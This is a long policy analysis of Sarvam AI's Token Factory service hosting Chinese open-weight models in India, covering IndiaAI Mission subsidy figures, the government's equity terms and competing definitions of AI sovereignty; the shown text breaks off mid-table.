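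The critics' main example comes from cybersecurity. Over the past two years, they write, underground markets have begun to sell prompts and answers taken from inference providers, at around $1,000 per terabyte. The files can include passwords for code repositories and the internet addresses of banks' core systems. Indian companies badly need someone to test and certify the AI services they use, but India has no mature standard for this work and few firms that do it. The critics ask why hundreds of startups aren't trying. This is a good question about the policy, because certifying AI services takes far less computing than training a large model, and a programme built around GPU subsidies will tend to leave it out.

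Token Factory's catalogue gives the critics some support. Its six Chinese models come from four companies, so China has enough good laboratories that an Indian competitor wants to sell models from several of them. That doesn't prove India would get the same result by spreading subsidies more widely, because Chinese authorities also back AI companies heavily.

### Who received the computing subsidy

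The figures behind the argument come from an analysis by ThePrint, an Indian news site, of 304 approvals on the mission's computing portal up to 8 October 2026. The table shows the breakdown that Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report, converted into crore. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows from the total.

| Recipients | Subsidy committed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of foundation models (16 approvals) | ₹1,058 crore | 83% |
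| Government departments and state-owned companies | about ₹159 crore | 12.5% |
| Researchers, students and fellows | ₹10 crore | 0.8% |
| Everyone else | about ₹47 crore | 3.7% |
| Total | ₹1,275 crore | 100% |

The 16 approvals for model builders averaged about ₹66 crore each, while the other 288 averaged about ₹0.75 crore. Some researchers received ₹18, which critics note is the price of a packet of biscuits. The ₹0.75 crore average may be the most damaging figure, because that group presumably includes the ordinary startups that would make up most of an AI industry.

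*India AI Mission* (2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, had similarly found in February that over 85% of a subsidy of more than ₹1,100 crore went to Indian generative models, including Sarvam's. The paper describes this money as "disbursed", but that can't be quite right, because according to its own table the entire mission was due to spend only about ₹819 crore by March 2026. The subsidy figure probably includes money that the government had approved but not yet paid, as ThePrint's figure does.

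The government prefers to count projects, and by that measure the programme looks much broader. By August it had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Of the first 190, 78 came from government bodies, 46 from startups and small businesses, and 30 from early-stage startups, according to an official breakdown in TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Both sets of figures can be right, because many applicants were approved but a few received nearly all the money.

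Some of this imbalance is unavoidable. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs for months, while a student may need one for a weekend. If the government had divided ₹1,058 crore evenly among 304 applicants, India would have no 105-billion-parameter model. The 83% is roughly what to expect when a country decides to train large models, which Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept as a legitimate priority.

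The researchers' ₹10 crore is harder to excuse because the mission isn't short of money. Takshashila Institution reports that the government cut its planned spending on the mission for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the following year. Raising the researchers' subsidy tenfold would cost about ₹91 crore, less than a tenth of that budget, and wouldn't require reducing Sarvam's. However, the approvals record only what the portal granted, not what people requested, so they can't show whether researchers were refused or whether few of them applied for much.

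Private investors have concentrated their money even more than the state has. Startups working on Indian-language AI raised $399 million in 2026, of which Sarvam raised $346 million, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). The government's backing may have drawn investors to Sarvam, or they may have chosen it independently. Either way, further subsidy would probably make more difference to another company.

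### What the critics would change

The online critics have not listed their demands. The obvious one is that Sarvam should drop the Chinese models, which would leave only Sarvam 105B and Gemma 4 31B in its general catalogue. Sarvam could address much of the complaint without dropping them, by selling foreign models under another name or by publishing how it divides its GPUs, engineers and income between hosting other companies' models and building its own. The government could make that disclosure a condition of its help with the trillion-parameter model. Bordoloi would leave Sarvam alone, arguing that a startup that fails because of "ideological purity" helps no one.

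Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan address the government instead. They object to committees handing out a scarce resource, and want the process judged on its openness and on how well it serves people at an early stage, not just on the winners' credentials. They also want patient investors, and officials to whom founders can complain without fear. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the subsidy should go to data rather than computing. He says computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, but nobody else is going to collect good data in India's many languages. Sarvam bought its own GPUs with private money, which gives his argument some support, although it raised most of that money only after the state had helped it train a large model.

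None of these proposals would stop Sarvam from selling DeepSeek. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan want entrepreneurs to be free to change direction when their first assumptions prove wrong, and they list inference infrastructure among the things an Indian AI industry needs.

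## The case for hosting Chinese models in India

Sarvam's founders deny that they have changed direction. In the Bloomberg interview that Business Standard carried on 19 November, Kumar said the company was still building models for India and would be a "full stack AI company". He said the commercial logic of Token Factory was straightforward, because training models takes a lot of capital and selling tokens brings some in. Raghavan talked mostly about data. In his fuller reply a few days later, reported by Rediff, Kumar added that Token Factory would give Indian companies cheap, fast access to open-weight models while meeting their need to keep data in the country.

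The founders and their outside supporters make four arguments between them. The first is that Indians will use Chinese models anyway, so it is better that an Indian company runs them. The second is that sovereignty means controlling where and how AI runs, and having several suppliers. The third is that income from serving models helps pay for building them, and the fourth is that the skill of serving models is worth having in India for its own sake. The sovereignty argument depends largely on how the word is defined, while the other three rest on claims about customers, money and engineers that evidence could settle.

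### If Indians will use these models anyway

Raghavan told Bloomberg that "data exfiltration is a possibility" whenever a model, open or proprietary, runs on outside servers. Without local hosting, he said, Indians would pay for tokens and then "double-pay with their own data". This argument applies equally to American and Chinese hosts, regardless of where the model was trained.

Sarvam's main competitors may well be American hosts, since all three companies whose customers it targets with migration guides are American. A bank that buys DeepSeek from Fireworks sends its loan files to the United States, not China, so moving to Sarvam would bring that data back to India. This helps anyone who wants Indian data kept in India, but it does little for people worried about China.

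The point about paying twice is strongest for consumer chatbots, whose makers often train on conversations. It is weaker for the developers and companies that Token Factory serves. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on its API customers' data by default. Raghavan could reply that providers can break their contractual promises. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite a report that gives this some support, in which Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, raised concerns about inference providers losing data and ignoring customers' instructions not to keep it. The same concerns apply to an Indian provider. Moving the servers to India doesn't make them harder to break into, though it does put them within reach of Indian courts and regulators if something goes wrong.

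Kumar is right about speed, but the gain is modest. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between Mumbai and the east coast of the United States, about 26,000 kilometres, takes at least 0.13 seconds. A person talking to a voice agent may notice that delay, but a bank waiting 25 seconds for a summary of a loan file won't.

This argument assumes that people who use DeepSeek on Token Factory would have used a Chinese model anyway. That is true of a customer who already used DeepSeek through an American host, but not of one who switches from Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. A company whose rules forbid sending data abroad couldn't have used DeepSeek without its own GPUs or another local host.

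That third customer is awkward for Sarvam, because Kumar names data residency as a need that the service meets. The more strictly a company must keep its data in India, the less likely it was already using a Chinese model on a foreign server. Such companies were also a partly protected market for Indian models, and by hosting DeepSeek in India, Sarvam has given up some of that protection for its own model. The customers may still benefit from a better choice of models, but they aren't just doing what they would have done anyway.

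### What sovereignty is taken to mean

A week before Token Factory launched, Srinivasan (2026) argued in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* that India needs to be a country that nobody can switch off, that its own citizens can trust and that the rest of the world finds useful. It doesn't need to win the race to build models. This definition of sovereignty suits Token Factory, although Srinivasan wasn't defending Sarvam. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek running in India is about as hard to switch off as an Indian model.

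This definition of sovereignty weakens Sarvam's case for state help. If India can get what it needs by downloading other countries' weights and running them at home, the state has less reason to help anyone train a trillion-parameter model. Sarvam wants that help, so it has to argue that sovereignty requires India to build models as well as host them.

Kumar's June warning about access and ownership fits this reading fairly well. He also told Business Today that the Fable ban was "a good instigation" for more people to recognise the need for sovereignty. Fable's customers had only access, whereas Sarvam has a copy of DeepSeek that it can keep running. But Sarvam doesn't have DeepSeek's training data, or the team and methods that will produce the next version, so it doesn't own the model in the sense Kumar seems to have meant. A critic who judges Token Factory by his June remark can reasonably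 say that it meets half the standard.

Choice among suppliers is the other half of the definition. If Z.ai stopped publishing its weights or let its models fall behind, customers could easily move to Moonshot AI or Google. This is useful protection against one laboratory's decisions, but poor protection against a decision in Beijing that bound all four Chinese laboratories. After such a decision, only Sarvam's and Google's models in the general catalogue would have a future.

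### Income for a model builder

Sarvam has an expensive model to pay for. Business Standard reports that the company intends its trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and additive manufacturing, work it considers too demanding for small models. Sarvam has also been preparing to sell more. Shortly before the launch, it appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, who had run Google Cloud in India, as its president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) treated the appointment as a sign that the company's priorities were shifting, and described turning its research into a lasting business as the harder test.

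The appointment fits Kumar's account of a laboratory that has finally found a way to earn money. It fits the critics' account equally well, since a company that hires a cloud executive and opens a cloud service may be turning into a cloud company. The service's profit after GPU costs, and the share of that profit Sarvam spends on training, would distinguish the two accounts.

Bordoloi is the clearest independent defender of this argument. He writes that Sarvam has investors who want returns and has to survive long enough to build models as good as the world's best. Chinese open-weight models are "cheap, capable, and legally redistributable", so selling them keeps the company going in the meantime. This is his reading of what Sarvam seems to be doing, and he gives no figures. He also grants that Chinese models raise data-security concerns.

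His column also argues, less helpfully for Sarvam, that India should not copy OpenAI or DeepSeek, because the race to build frontier models has too many players, costs too much and moves too fast for a newcomer to catch up. He prefers the example of the early internet, when Indian companies let others build the networks and computers and created a large services industry on top of them.

It's hard to hold both views, because if a newcomer can't catch up, there isn't much point in selling access to DeepSeek to pay for the attempt. Bordoloi's wider view is that hosting and applying other people's models is a respectable business in itself. That may be the more realistic defence of Token Factory, but Sarvam can't adopt it while the government is supporting its trillion-parameter model, and doing so would confirm what the critics suspect.

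### Serving models as a national skill

Sarvam's best evidence that it always meant to do this kind of work comes from an earlier dispute over whether a subsidised company should publish its weights. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reports that Kumar answered critics by pointing to Sarvam's pledge to "drive down inference costs within India". Cheap inference was therefore one of the public benefits he offered in return for support. That dispute concerned Sarvam's own models, and most people would have assumed the pledge did too, but its wording also covers offering DeepSeek cheaply.

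His remark to Das (2025), in *Sarvam AI Charts Full-Stack Future With Model, Apps*, that "we're not just a model builder" supports the case less. The other business he mentioned there was applications, which is fairly different from renting out a competitor's model.

The skill is real, and engineers learn much of it only by handling heavy traffic, which hundreds of billions of DeepSeek tokens a day provide. Business Today's March cover story (2026) carried a broader version of the argument, that sovereignty "has to be built across all these layers", not only in the model.

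It is less clear how much of the skill is India's own. NVIDIA describes a joint engineering effort in which its engineers helped build Sarvam's models and make them run faster. One reported gain was 2.8-fold, at settings that give each user quicker replies. Kumar credited NVIDIA's chips, networking and software with turning Sarvam's research machines into a production system. "That's what it takes to build sovereign AI at a national scale," he said in a customer story published by NVIDIA.

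This is an odd use of "sovereign", since the system is made almost entirely of one American company's products. But engineers have to learn to run large models on somebody's chips, and those who learn on NVIDIA's will keep the skill if they later switch to another supplier's. The capability argument depends only on Indian engineers being able to do the work, which is much easier to achieve than making everything they use in India.

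### Others who did it first

Another Indian company, Krutrim, hosted Chinese models before Sarvam did. At the end of January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Krutrim put DeepSeek's models on its own cloud in India. Krutrim is the AI company of Bhavish Aggarwal, who founded the ride-hailing firm Ola. It was also training Indian models and presenting itself as a national effort. Aggarwal's reasoning was close to Kumar's. He argued that India couldn't let itself be left behind, and that hosting DeepSeek was a first step while Krutrim built its own models.

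The government had the same idea. In the week that MeitY called for proposals to build Indian foundation models, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of the programme, said that India would host DeepSeek on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. This is probably the best precedent Sarvam has, because he saw no conflict between training Indian models and running a Chinese one in India, and he made that clear before Sarvam had received any of the mission's support.

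BharatRouter is a gateway that passes a customer's request to whichever provider suits it best on price, speed or reliability. One account, paid in rupees, gives access to models from Krutrim and Sarvam along with foreign ones, including proprietary frontier models. A developer who wants data to stay in India adds an "india_only" instruction to the request. BharatRouter is a weaker precedent for selling Chinese models, because its introductory documentation names no Chinese laboratory, but it shows that it was already ordinary for an Indian company to offer Indian and foreign models through one API. Companies can also avoid such services by renting GPUs from an Indian cloud such as E2E Networks and loading DeepSeek themselves.

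None of this seems to have caused anything like November's row, so the presence of Chinese models can't by itself explain the anger. Krutrim was hosting DeepSeek when the 2020 border clash was more recent. Sarvam differed because it had trained its main model with the mission's help, accepted praise from ministers and signed an agreement with the Defence Ministry. Timing probably mattered too. In January 2025 India had no large model of its own to compare with R1, and many people in Indian AI admired what DeepSeek had done. By November 2026 the catalogue included an Indian model, and it looked outnumbered.

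Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud since January 2025. In May 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told American senators that the company didn't let its employees use DeepSeek's app, because their data might go to China and Chinese propaganda might shape the answers. Microsoft therefore makes the same distinction as Raghavan, between using DeepSeek's servers and hosting a copy of its weights, in a country at least as wary of China as India is. Microsoft also said it had tested R1 for safety before offering it, and Smith said the company had altered the model to remove harmful effects. Sarvam didn't promise to do either for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

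AI Singapore, a government-funded national programme, went further than hosting a Chinese model. In November 2025 it released a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, built on Alibaba's Qwen, so public money went directly into improving a Chinese model. But Singapore has no border dispute with China and had not promised its citizens independence from Chinese technology. Microsoft's home country is a rival of China, but Microsoft receives no subsidy for building a national model. Sarvam's position is harder to defend than either of theirs because it receives public money to build a national model in a country that is a rival of China.

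### Why the host should be Sarvam

Even if the defenders are right that an Indian host is better than a foreign one, that host need not be a company that the state helped to train Indian models. Krutrim could host the Chinese models, and so could an Indian cloud company that has never trained a model. If the only aim were to keep data in the country, an American company with data centres in India might also be suitable. India would get nearly all the benefits that Raghavan described to Bloomberg, and no one would have to justify a national champion selling DeepSeek.

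Sarvam therefore needs reasons that apply specifically to Sarvam. The obvious one is money. Kumar says that Sarvam's token sales support the training of an Indian model, whereas an ordinary cloud company doesn't have to put any of its profit from DeepSeek into training one. The engineering argument is also stronger for Sarvam than for a company with no models of its own, because the same team can apply what it learns to Sarvam 105B.

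A third reason is that hosting Chinese models could bring Sarvam's own models more users. Raghavan told Business Today in February that sovereign AI efforts would struggle without large-scale adoption in India, and he wanted the government to be an early customer. A shared catalogue might increase adoption without government orders, because developers who come for DeepSeek can quickly try Sarvam 105B with the same API key, at a lower price. However, developers who come for Sarvam 105B can try DeepSeek just as quickly, and Sarvam recommends a Chinese model for coding.

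All three reasons are about what Sarvam does with its customers and their money, so no definition of sovereignty can show whether they hold. If the profits are small, if Sarvam spends them on more GPUs for DeepSeek, or if customers mostly switch from the Indian model to the Chinese ones, an ordinary cloud company would have been the better host.

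## What public money paid for and what the government asks in return

The IndiaAI Mission's subsidy went towards renting 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs owned by Yotta, so Sarvam finished its training run with a model but no chips of its own. The rental cost ₹246.71 crore, of which the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Those figures date from when the government had chosen only four model builders. No later figure for Sarvam's subsidy seems to be public, but the total is probably higher because the government now also supports Sarvam's trillion-parameter model.

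### How the subsidy works

MeitY first asked cloud companies to bid for places on an approved list. The lowest bid for each type of chip set the price, and other companies could join only by matching it. The lowest bid for a six-month rental of the kind of H100 that Sarvam used was ₹139 an hour, compared with a published market price of ₹400.50, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Approved developers rent chips from companies on the list at the lowest-bid price, and the mission pays up to 40% of the bill.

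Sarvam's figures fit this scheme almost exactly. Renting 4,096 GPUs at ₹139 an hour for 180 days costs about ₹246 crore. The ₹98.68 crore subsidy is 40% of the reported bill, which would leave Sarvam to pay about ₹148 crore. At the published market price, the same rental would have cost about ₹709 crore, so by that measure the bidding saved Sarvam more than the subsidy did. The real saving was smaller, because customers who rent thousands of GPUs rarely pay list prices. The lower price cost taxpayers nothing, but Sarvam could get it only because the government let it rent through the mission.

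Other accounts of the subsidy differ from this one. Outlook Business based its headline on a Moneycontrol report that the government pays all the computing costs of foundation models and 40% of the costs of other work. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau (PIB) put Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore, which is the whole bill. In another explainer that month, PIB wrote that startups building sovereign models get help with up to 25% of their computing costs.

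The 40% figure is most likely what the mission counts as subsidy. webindia123 reports that Kumar referred to a 40% discount in November. Outlook Business put the mission's total GPU subsidy payments by then at about ₹111.85 crore, which is too little to include ₹246.71 crore for Sarvam. But the government may have covered the rest of the bill in some other way, and the reported size of its shareholding is some reason to suspect it did.

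### How support turns into shares

In return for the support, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, according to a June 2026 report in Free Press Journal, which cites The Economic Times. These are loans that must convert into shares at an agreed point instead of being repaid in cash. The government expected them to convert into a 1–2% stake in the company during Sarvam's $300 million funding round.

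The share price in that round helps to test the figure. HCLTech agreed to pay ₹1,427.25 crore for 10.46% of Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech to acquire 10.46 per cent stake in Sarvam AI*, so 1% cost about ₹136 crore. At that price, ₹98.68 crore of debentures would become 0.7% of the company, below the reported range, and ₹246.72 crore would become 1.8%. Either the debentures cover more than the 40% subsidy, or they convert at a lower price than HCLTech paid. Bringing the smaller sum up to 1% would take a discount of about 28%, which would be generous even for an early investor.

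If the government gets 1–2% of Sarvam, "subsidy" would be a slightly misleading word for what would be a small investment by taxpayers. At HCLTech's price, the shares would be worth between ₹136 crore and ₹273 crore on paper, more than the reported subsidy. Taxpayers would also gain when Sarvam makes money from DeepSeek through Token Factory, but a stake of that size normally gives a shareholder very little say over what a company sells.

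In June 2025 MeitY was considering a larger stake, 2–4% of each startup that received GPUs, according to founders cited in *AI Firms Getting GPU Sops May See Govt at the Table* (Das, 2025). The rise in Sarvam's valuation may explain the lower figure, because the same support buys a smaller share of a more valuable company.

Nobody seems to have reported the conversion, though it should have happened if the June account was right about the timing. Sarvam had raised $234 million of the round by June, and Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* that Nvidia joined a $75 million extension in August. Together these sums exceed the $300 million target. But in August veda.ng, an independent blog that tracks the mission's spending, still listed the debenture contracts and any converted holding as unverified. It also noted that the government's February reply to Parliament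 about the mission does not include the terms.

### The conditions

MeitY issued its call for proposals on 30 January 2025, and Janmabhumi, an Indian newspaper, reproduced much of the text. The ministry wanted models trained on Indian data to address Indian problems in fields such as health, farming and education. It would pay developers in grants or computing credits as they reached agreed milestones. A developer would own its model but give the government a perpetual licence to use it for public purposes. The mission could later invest more in exchange for shares, on terms both sides accepted.

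The call contains no exclusivity clause and no restriction on selling other companies' models. Its terms on commercial activity tend to favor Sarvam. Applicants had to supply financial projections and a plan for sustaining themselves, and they could raise money from venture capitalists. MeitY also included "commercial viability" among its criteria.

Even the subsidised models did not have to be purely Indian technology. In a question-and-answer session before the first deadline, Abhishek Singh, the official who ran the mission, said that applicants could build on existing open-source models if they convinced the expert panel, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. He added that the selected model "will be monetised", with the government free to use it for the public good. On those terms, a startup could have asked for public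 money to adapt DeepSeek. In *The government of India selects Sarvam* (2025), Sarvam AI instead committed to the harder task of building a model from scratch.

As part of its selection, Sarvam was to develop an "open source 120 billion parameter AI model" for governance and public services, according to PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The announcement named two uses, "2047: Citizen Connect" and "AI4Pragati". Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI Will Build India's First Indigenous AI Foundational model* reported that Sarvam had asked for six months.

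The company published its 105-billion-parameter model about eleven months after that. The model was late and an eighth smaller than promised, which isn't a serious failure for a first attempt at this scale. Sarvam also published the weights, which were the most valuable part of the promise. It is harder to tell what became of the two government applications, and Krishnan mentioned only models when he described in November what the support had produced.

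The table separates the conditions anyone can read from those known only to Sarvam and the government.

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverables | An open-source model of 120 billion parameters, with two named government uses | The milestones, and whether Sarvam met each of them |
| Payment | In stages, as grants or computing credits | Dates, final amounts and the support for the trillion-parameter model |
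| Ownership | The developer owns the model, and the government may use it for public purposes | Any changes in the final agreement |
| Shares | The mission may take equity if both sides agree | The terms of the debentures, and whether they have converted |
| Commercial use | Applicants had to show that they could support themselves | Any limits on Sarvam's other business |
| Foreign models | The call contains no restriction | Any restriction in the final agreement |

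Selected applicants were to receive "formal funding or investment agreements", according to IndiaAI's *Information webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*. Sarvam's agreement should contain most of the missing terms, but neither Sarvam nor the government appears to have published it. It might include an exclusivity clause, though nothing in the call suggests one. Critics who say that Sarvam broke its word to the government therefore cannot cite a published condition, but they have a better case that the government should have asked for more.

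### Who paid for Token Factory's chips

In the Bloomberg interview that Business Standard carried, Raghavan said, "Those chips are entirely funded by private money." Kumar wrote on X that Sarvam had "privately procured" the GPUs, which could mean either buying or renting them.

The claim is plausible, because Sarvam had the money. HCLTech's investment alone was more than fourteen times the reported subsidy, and Sarvam said it would spend part of the new funding on training and inference infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Indian AI startup Sarvam raises $234M in Series B at $1.5B valuation*. The timing also fits, since HCLTech expected to complete its purchase within about two weeks of signing in June, and Sarvam opened its restricted beta of GLM-5.2 in August.

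Sarvam rented the subsidised GPUs for six months, according to reports that veda.ng cites. It published the resulting models in March 2026, so it had very probably finished with that allocation before Token Factory opened. But if the newer support for the trillion-parameter model has already given Sarvam subsidised GPUs, it could use them to answer DeepSeek requests when they would otherwise be idle. There is no evidence that it does, and the cloud company's usage logs would show whether it does.

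Even that might not break the mission's rules. PIB described its GPU pool as a common platform for "training and inference", and Outlook Business reported that the ordinary 40% subsidy covers inference. A startup could apparently apply for subsidized GPUs to run a service, and the published terms don't restrict whose models it may serve. The separation Sarvam says it has kept between the two activities therefore goes further than the public conditions seem to require.

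Sarvam might not have raised so much private money without public support. Investors valued the company at $1.5 billion soon after it released models trained on subsidised computing. They were presumably paying partly for those models and for Sarvam's standing as the government's first choice. Some of the money then went into infrastructure of the kind that runs Token Factory. Raghavan's statement can be accurate about who paid for the chips, but it leaves out why the investors were willing to pay.

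Sarvam's engineers also gained skills from the subsidised work. NVIDIA reports that they trained on more than 4,000 GPUs at once with almost no loss of efficiency, and cut the time needed to deploy a model from weeks to minutes. Some of this must help them run DeepSeek. The software and habits from speeding up Sarvam 30B would carry over easily too. The government may also have paid some salaries, since the call allowed grants as well as computing credits, though no public record shows how Sarvam used any grant.

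These benefits are real, but they are weak evidence that Sarvam misused public money. A government subsidises research partly so that engineers will gain skills and private investors will put in money too. If Sarvam could never use those skills on a foreign model, the government would also have to object when a Sarvam engineer left for a cloud company that hosts DeepSeek.

The government can, however, recover part of the benefit to Sarvam's valuation. If subsidised models made the company more valuable, a state that owns shares gains along with the other investors. The official quoted by The Economic Times gave roughly this reason for the arrangement, saying that the public had to receive some form of value for its support. The state gains this way only if the debentures convert to shares on fair terms, so people worried about public money have more reason to ask about the debentures than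 about the chips.

A few records would settle most of the factual questions:

- The purchase orders or leases for Token Factory's GPUs, and proof of which account paid for them.
- The cloud companies' logs for every subsidised allocation, including any for the trillion-parameter model.
- Sarvam's funding agreement and milestone reports, with an account of how it spent any grant.
- The debenture terms, and the notice that an Indian company has to file with the Registrar of Companies when it issues new shares.

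Sarvam could ask an auditor to check the leases and logs and publish only the conclusion, which would keep its prices and customer information confidential. Citizens can also request government documents under India's Right to Information Act, although officials may withhold commercial secrets. If the share filing exists, it should be the easiest record to find.

### What Krishnan's statement rests on

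Krishnan told reporters on 25 November that MeitY saw no misuse, citing what Sarvam had told the ministry and "the experience that people have". He did not mention an audit, an invoice or a usage log. According to webindia123, he relied mostly on distinguishing the Indian models the mission supports from Sarvam's separate commercial service.

This matches the published terms and is the best part of his answer. He also argued that AI companies "require a revenue model", which is consistent with the call's request for financial projections from applicants. He said several other startups had approached MeitY with similar services.

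Krishnan then defended hosting itself. Government departments already use what he called "harness-based services", in which software surrounds one or more models and passes work to them. He said the government uses open-weight models this way so that "the data does not leak out of the country". If those models include DeepSeek or Qwen, the state is doing what critics want Sarvam to stop doing, but he may have meant only Sarvam's own models or Google's Gemma.

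A finding of misuse would also have embarrassed MeitY, which chose Sarvam, still supports it and may own part of it through the debentures. However, MeitY oversees the agreement and can demand the records. His statement is good evidence that the government doesn't object to Token Factory, but weaker evidence about which GPUs run it.

### Whether any rule covers foreign models

No published rule appears to stop a company like Sarvam from hosting a Chinese model. Indian officials have made several statements about foreign AI since January 2025, and they are not all consistent.

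Vaishnaw's remark that India would host DeepSeek on Indian servers is the government statement most favourable to Sarvam. Sarvam can cite it as a sign of what the government found acceptable, but a minister's spoken remark has no legal force, and it gave no company any new permission. MeitY also left the remark out of its long press release that week on the mission's new initiatives.

The finance ministry took a more cautious position at almost the same time. In an internal advisory dated 29 January 2025, which Reuters reported the following week, it told its own staff to avoid AI tools such as the American ChatGPT and the Chinese DeepSeek on office computers and devices. The ministry said it was concerned about the confidentiality of government documents, which depends on where the documents are sent. Running DeepSeek on servers the government trusts would address much of that concern, although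 staff would still need permission to use it.

Krishnan went to Washington in June 2026, shortly after the US had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. He asked for assurances that India would not suddenly lose access to systems such as Claude, according to the ANI report *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). India needed lasting access because it wanted to build such models into its digital infrastructure. The request makes it unlikely that the government had a policy against foreign models.

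The plan reported on 9 November 2026 is stricter. Unnamed officials told Business Standard that the government might ask central and state departments in critical sectors to avoid non-Indian companies' frontier models completely. The government had already asked defence bodies to review how they could use systems developed under the mission. One official said that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading ones, but did not explain how this was measured. The plan was still only likely, and it concerned what departments use, so it would not prevent a private company from selling DeepSeek to a bank.

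Such a rule could still affect Token Factory, because the officials' criterion was who developed the model. Two weeks later, Krishnan's was whether the data stays in India. DeepSeek on Sarvam's servers meets Krishnan's criterion, but it would not meet the officials' if they count open-weight models as frontier systems. A defence department could then buy Sarvam 105B from Token Factory but not the Chinese models hosted there. Sarvam could still sell DeepSeek to private customers and would face less competition for government contracts.

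## How much control a country gains by running foreign models at home

Researchers disagree about AI sovereignty much as Indian officials do, and their definitions lead to different verdicts on Token Factory.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines the term as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. By that definition, the Chinese models in Token Factory give India little sovereignty, because India has no say in how DeepSeek trains a model or whether it releases another. Sarvam 105B gives India more, though running it on American chips limits that control.

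*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a paper about the resources that AI data centres use, defines sovereignty more loosely. A country must be able to govern important AI systems under its own law and keep enough practical control over data, computing, model adaptation and safety. Token Factory does well by this definition, because Sarvam decides who may use its copy of DeepSeek and an Indian court can order the company to stop running it. The definition does not require Indians to have trained the model.

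Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, set the strictest standard. They call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if all the datasets, computations and weights that went into it are public, so that an outsider could rebuild it. DeepSeek's models fail because the company hasn't published its training data. Sarvam 105B seems to fail too, since Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes datasets that the company "curated in-house". An American model would count as sovereign even for India if its makers had published everything. Lin and colleagues met the standard using a handful of GPUs, but for a small tool that sorts search results, and they say they aren't trying to build a general-purpose model.

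When Sarvam published its weights in March, CIOL reported that some people doubted whether a model could be sovereign if anyone in the world could download it. They seem to think sovereignty requires having something that others lack. Lin and colleagues use the word to mean having something that others can't take away, and only that meaning gives Token Factory much of a defence.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the technology, and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition. This is a better way to judge Token Factory, because India's control over the weights is very different from its control over the chips.

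### The test in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for every customer. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

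The government was apparently concerned about a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic complied, but said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique and that other public models could do the same things.

On 26 June a further letter exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model, Mythos 5. Anthropic restored foreign access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after nineteen days, with tighter safeguards. Indian companies could use Anthropic's other Claude models throughout, but they lost the best one without notice and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, usually without any remedy in their contracts. Indian companies have a good deal at stake in such decisions. Tata Consultancy Services, one of the country's largest IT firms, is to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees, according to Anthropic.

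Renting the models from a data centre in India would not have prevented the loss of access. The order bound the models' supplier regardless of who ran the servers, so customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment. An American cloud company with servers in Mumbai could have kept an Indian bank's files in the country and still had to turn the model off. To be protected against this kind of withdrawal, the customer or a host it trusted needed to have the weights.

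Sarvam has the weights of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If Beijing gave DeepSeek the order that Washington gave Anthropic, DeepSeek could close its own API to Indians and take down the download page, but Sarvam's copy would still run. To stop it, someone would have to act against Sarvam, through an Indian court or by breaking into its systems. For this reason, Woodward and Rogoyski call open-weight models a hedge that no producing government can switch off.

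Two days after the ban began, Kumar said that anyone whose most important technology has "external control loops" has to accept being vulnerable, according to Business Today. He defined sovereign AI as "being able to use and improve AI systems within their own perimeters", a softer standard than the one in his remark about ownership. Token Factory meets this standard if further training of DeepSeek's weights counts as improvement. In the same post, Kumar said that Sarvam was preparing an inference platform for banks, governments and companies, so his warning was also an advertisement for what became Token Factory, though a fair one as far as the weights are concerned.

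### What could be taken away at each layer

The table compares three ways an Indian customer can use a model. It lists who could withdraw or change each layer. The last row describes what would be left if foreign suppliers cut India off completely.

| Layer | A foreign company's own API | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Indian GPUs | Sarvam 105B on the same GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The maker supplies them, so the customer needs none | The US can stop new sales, and could object to this use | The US can stop new sales |
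| Data centre | The maker or its cloud partner can shut the customer out | Its operator or Indian authorities can shut it down | Its operator or Indian authorities can shut it down |
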